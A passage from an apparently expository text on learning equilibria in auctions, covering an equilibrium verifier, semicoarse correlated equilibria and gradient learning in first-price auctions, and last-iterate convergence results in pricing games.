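Price competition and auctions also violate the theorem's continuity assumption, since a tiny change in a price or bid can decide who wins. Pieroth and colleagues therefore checked the verifier separately on a two-stage auction whose exact loss was zero. The verifier overestimated the loss with few simulations and gave slightly negative values with many simulations on a coarse grid. The small losses in the table are good evidence, but not proof, that the profiles are close to equilibrium.

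The verifier is also useful when there is no known equilibrium for comparison. In the two-stage second-price auction with three bidders, giving each bidder its own network consistently led to an asymmetric profile in which two bid more than in the symmetric equilibrium and one bid less. Pieroth and colleagues found no such equilibrium in the literature. With PPO, each bidder's estimated loss was at most 0.0007.

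### Why gradient learners do well in first-price auctions

If bidders draw their private values independently from the same distribution, a first-price auction has a unique equilibrium under standard regularity conditions, and gradient learners come close to it. But the game satisfies neither monotonicity nor the weaker Minty property, so the usual convergence theorems for gradient methods do not apply, and the learners' success needs another explanation.

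No-regret theory guarantees only that average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs). Ahunbay and Bichler showed in 2024 that this set contains only the equilibrium when the cumulative distribution of values is strictly concave, which means low values are more likely than high ones. When high values are more likely, the set can stay large no matter how fine the bid grid is, and it can include outcomes far from equilibrium.

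Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, define a smaller set that still contains the long-run averages of gradient play. They describe a deviation by the rate $d(a',a)$ at which it moves probability from bid $a$ to bid $a'$. A CCE has to withstand only deviations to a fixed bid, while a correlated equilibrium has to withstand every rule that replaces one recommended bid with another. The new concept, Bayesian semicoarse correlated equilibrium, lies in between. For each private value, it considers deviations of the form

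$$d(a',a)=Q(a',a)+q(a'),$$

where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix. The rates out of each bid must balance, and no rate between two different bids may be negative.

One such deviation swaps two bids, so the player bids 0.3 when told to bid 0.4 and 0.4 when told to bid 0.3. Swaps alone rule out some poor CCEs. In the earlier game with the coin, two players coordinated on left or right but never took the coin. Swapping "leave" and "take" on the same side gains each player 0.1 per round, so that outcome is not a semicoarse equilibrium.

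The symmetry of $Q$ connects these deviations to gradient learning. Let $x$ be a bidder's mixed strategy for one private value, and let

$$h(x)=\tfrac12x^\top Qx+q^\top x.$$

The gradient of $h$ is $Qx+q$, which is the direction of the deviation. While the bidder follows its payoff gradient, $h$ rises at least as fast as the payoff would if the bidder moved in that direction. Because $h$ is bounded, its average rate of increase tends to zero, so the average gain from the deviation cannot stay positive.

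This argument leads to the paper's main theorem. In any finite game with private information, if all players use projected gradient ascent with exact gradients and suitable step sizes, every limit of their time-averaged play is a semicoarse equilibrium. The theorem does not imply that the set of semicoarse equilibria is close to a Nash equilibrium.

Bürgermeister and colleagues divided values and bids into $\xi$ equal steps and used linear programming to find the semicoarse equilibrium farthest from the continuous auction's Nash equilibrium. In one case with two bidders, where high values were more likely, each bidder's Nash equilibrium bid is two thirds of their value. The largest mean squared distance from those bids fell roughly like $1/(10\xi)$, so with 20 steps the typical error per bid could be as large as about 0.07.

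Going from 20 steps to 30 increases the size of the programs from about 45,000 variables to 180,000 and the running time from 20 seconds to 11 minutes, and Bürgermeister and colleagues did not try finer grids. The set shrank more slowly when high values were much more likely than low ones, or when bidders' values were almost certain. They have no proof that the semicoarse set shrinks to the equilibrium, except in cases where the set of CCEs already does. Their theorem covers only averages of play, not the strategies the bidders end up with, and it assumes exact gradients, while bidders in practice estimate them from sampled auctions. The computations cover two bidders with the same distribution of values.

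*Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* (2026) proves that the strategies themselves converge in a class of games that includes first-price auctions. The proof covers a gradient scheme that runs on finer and finer grids, starting from a continuous pricing rule within set bounds. For first-price auctions, the paper also gives an explicit bound on the number of rounds. When the grid is fixed, the scheme converges almost surely with noisy gradient estimates. The limit is a symmetric equilibrium in which each player's price depends only on its own private cost, so the result does not extend to players who must learn about a changing hidden state.
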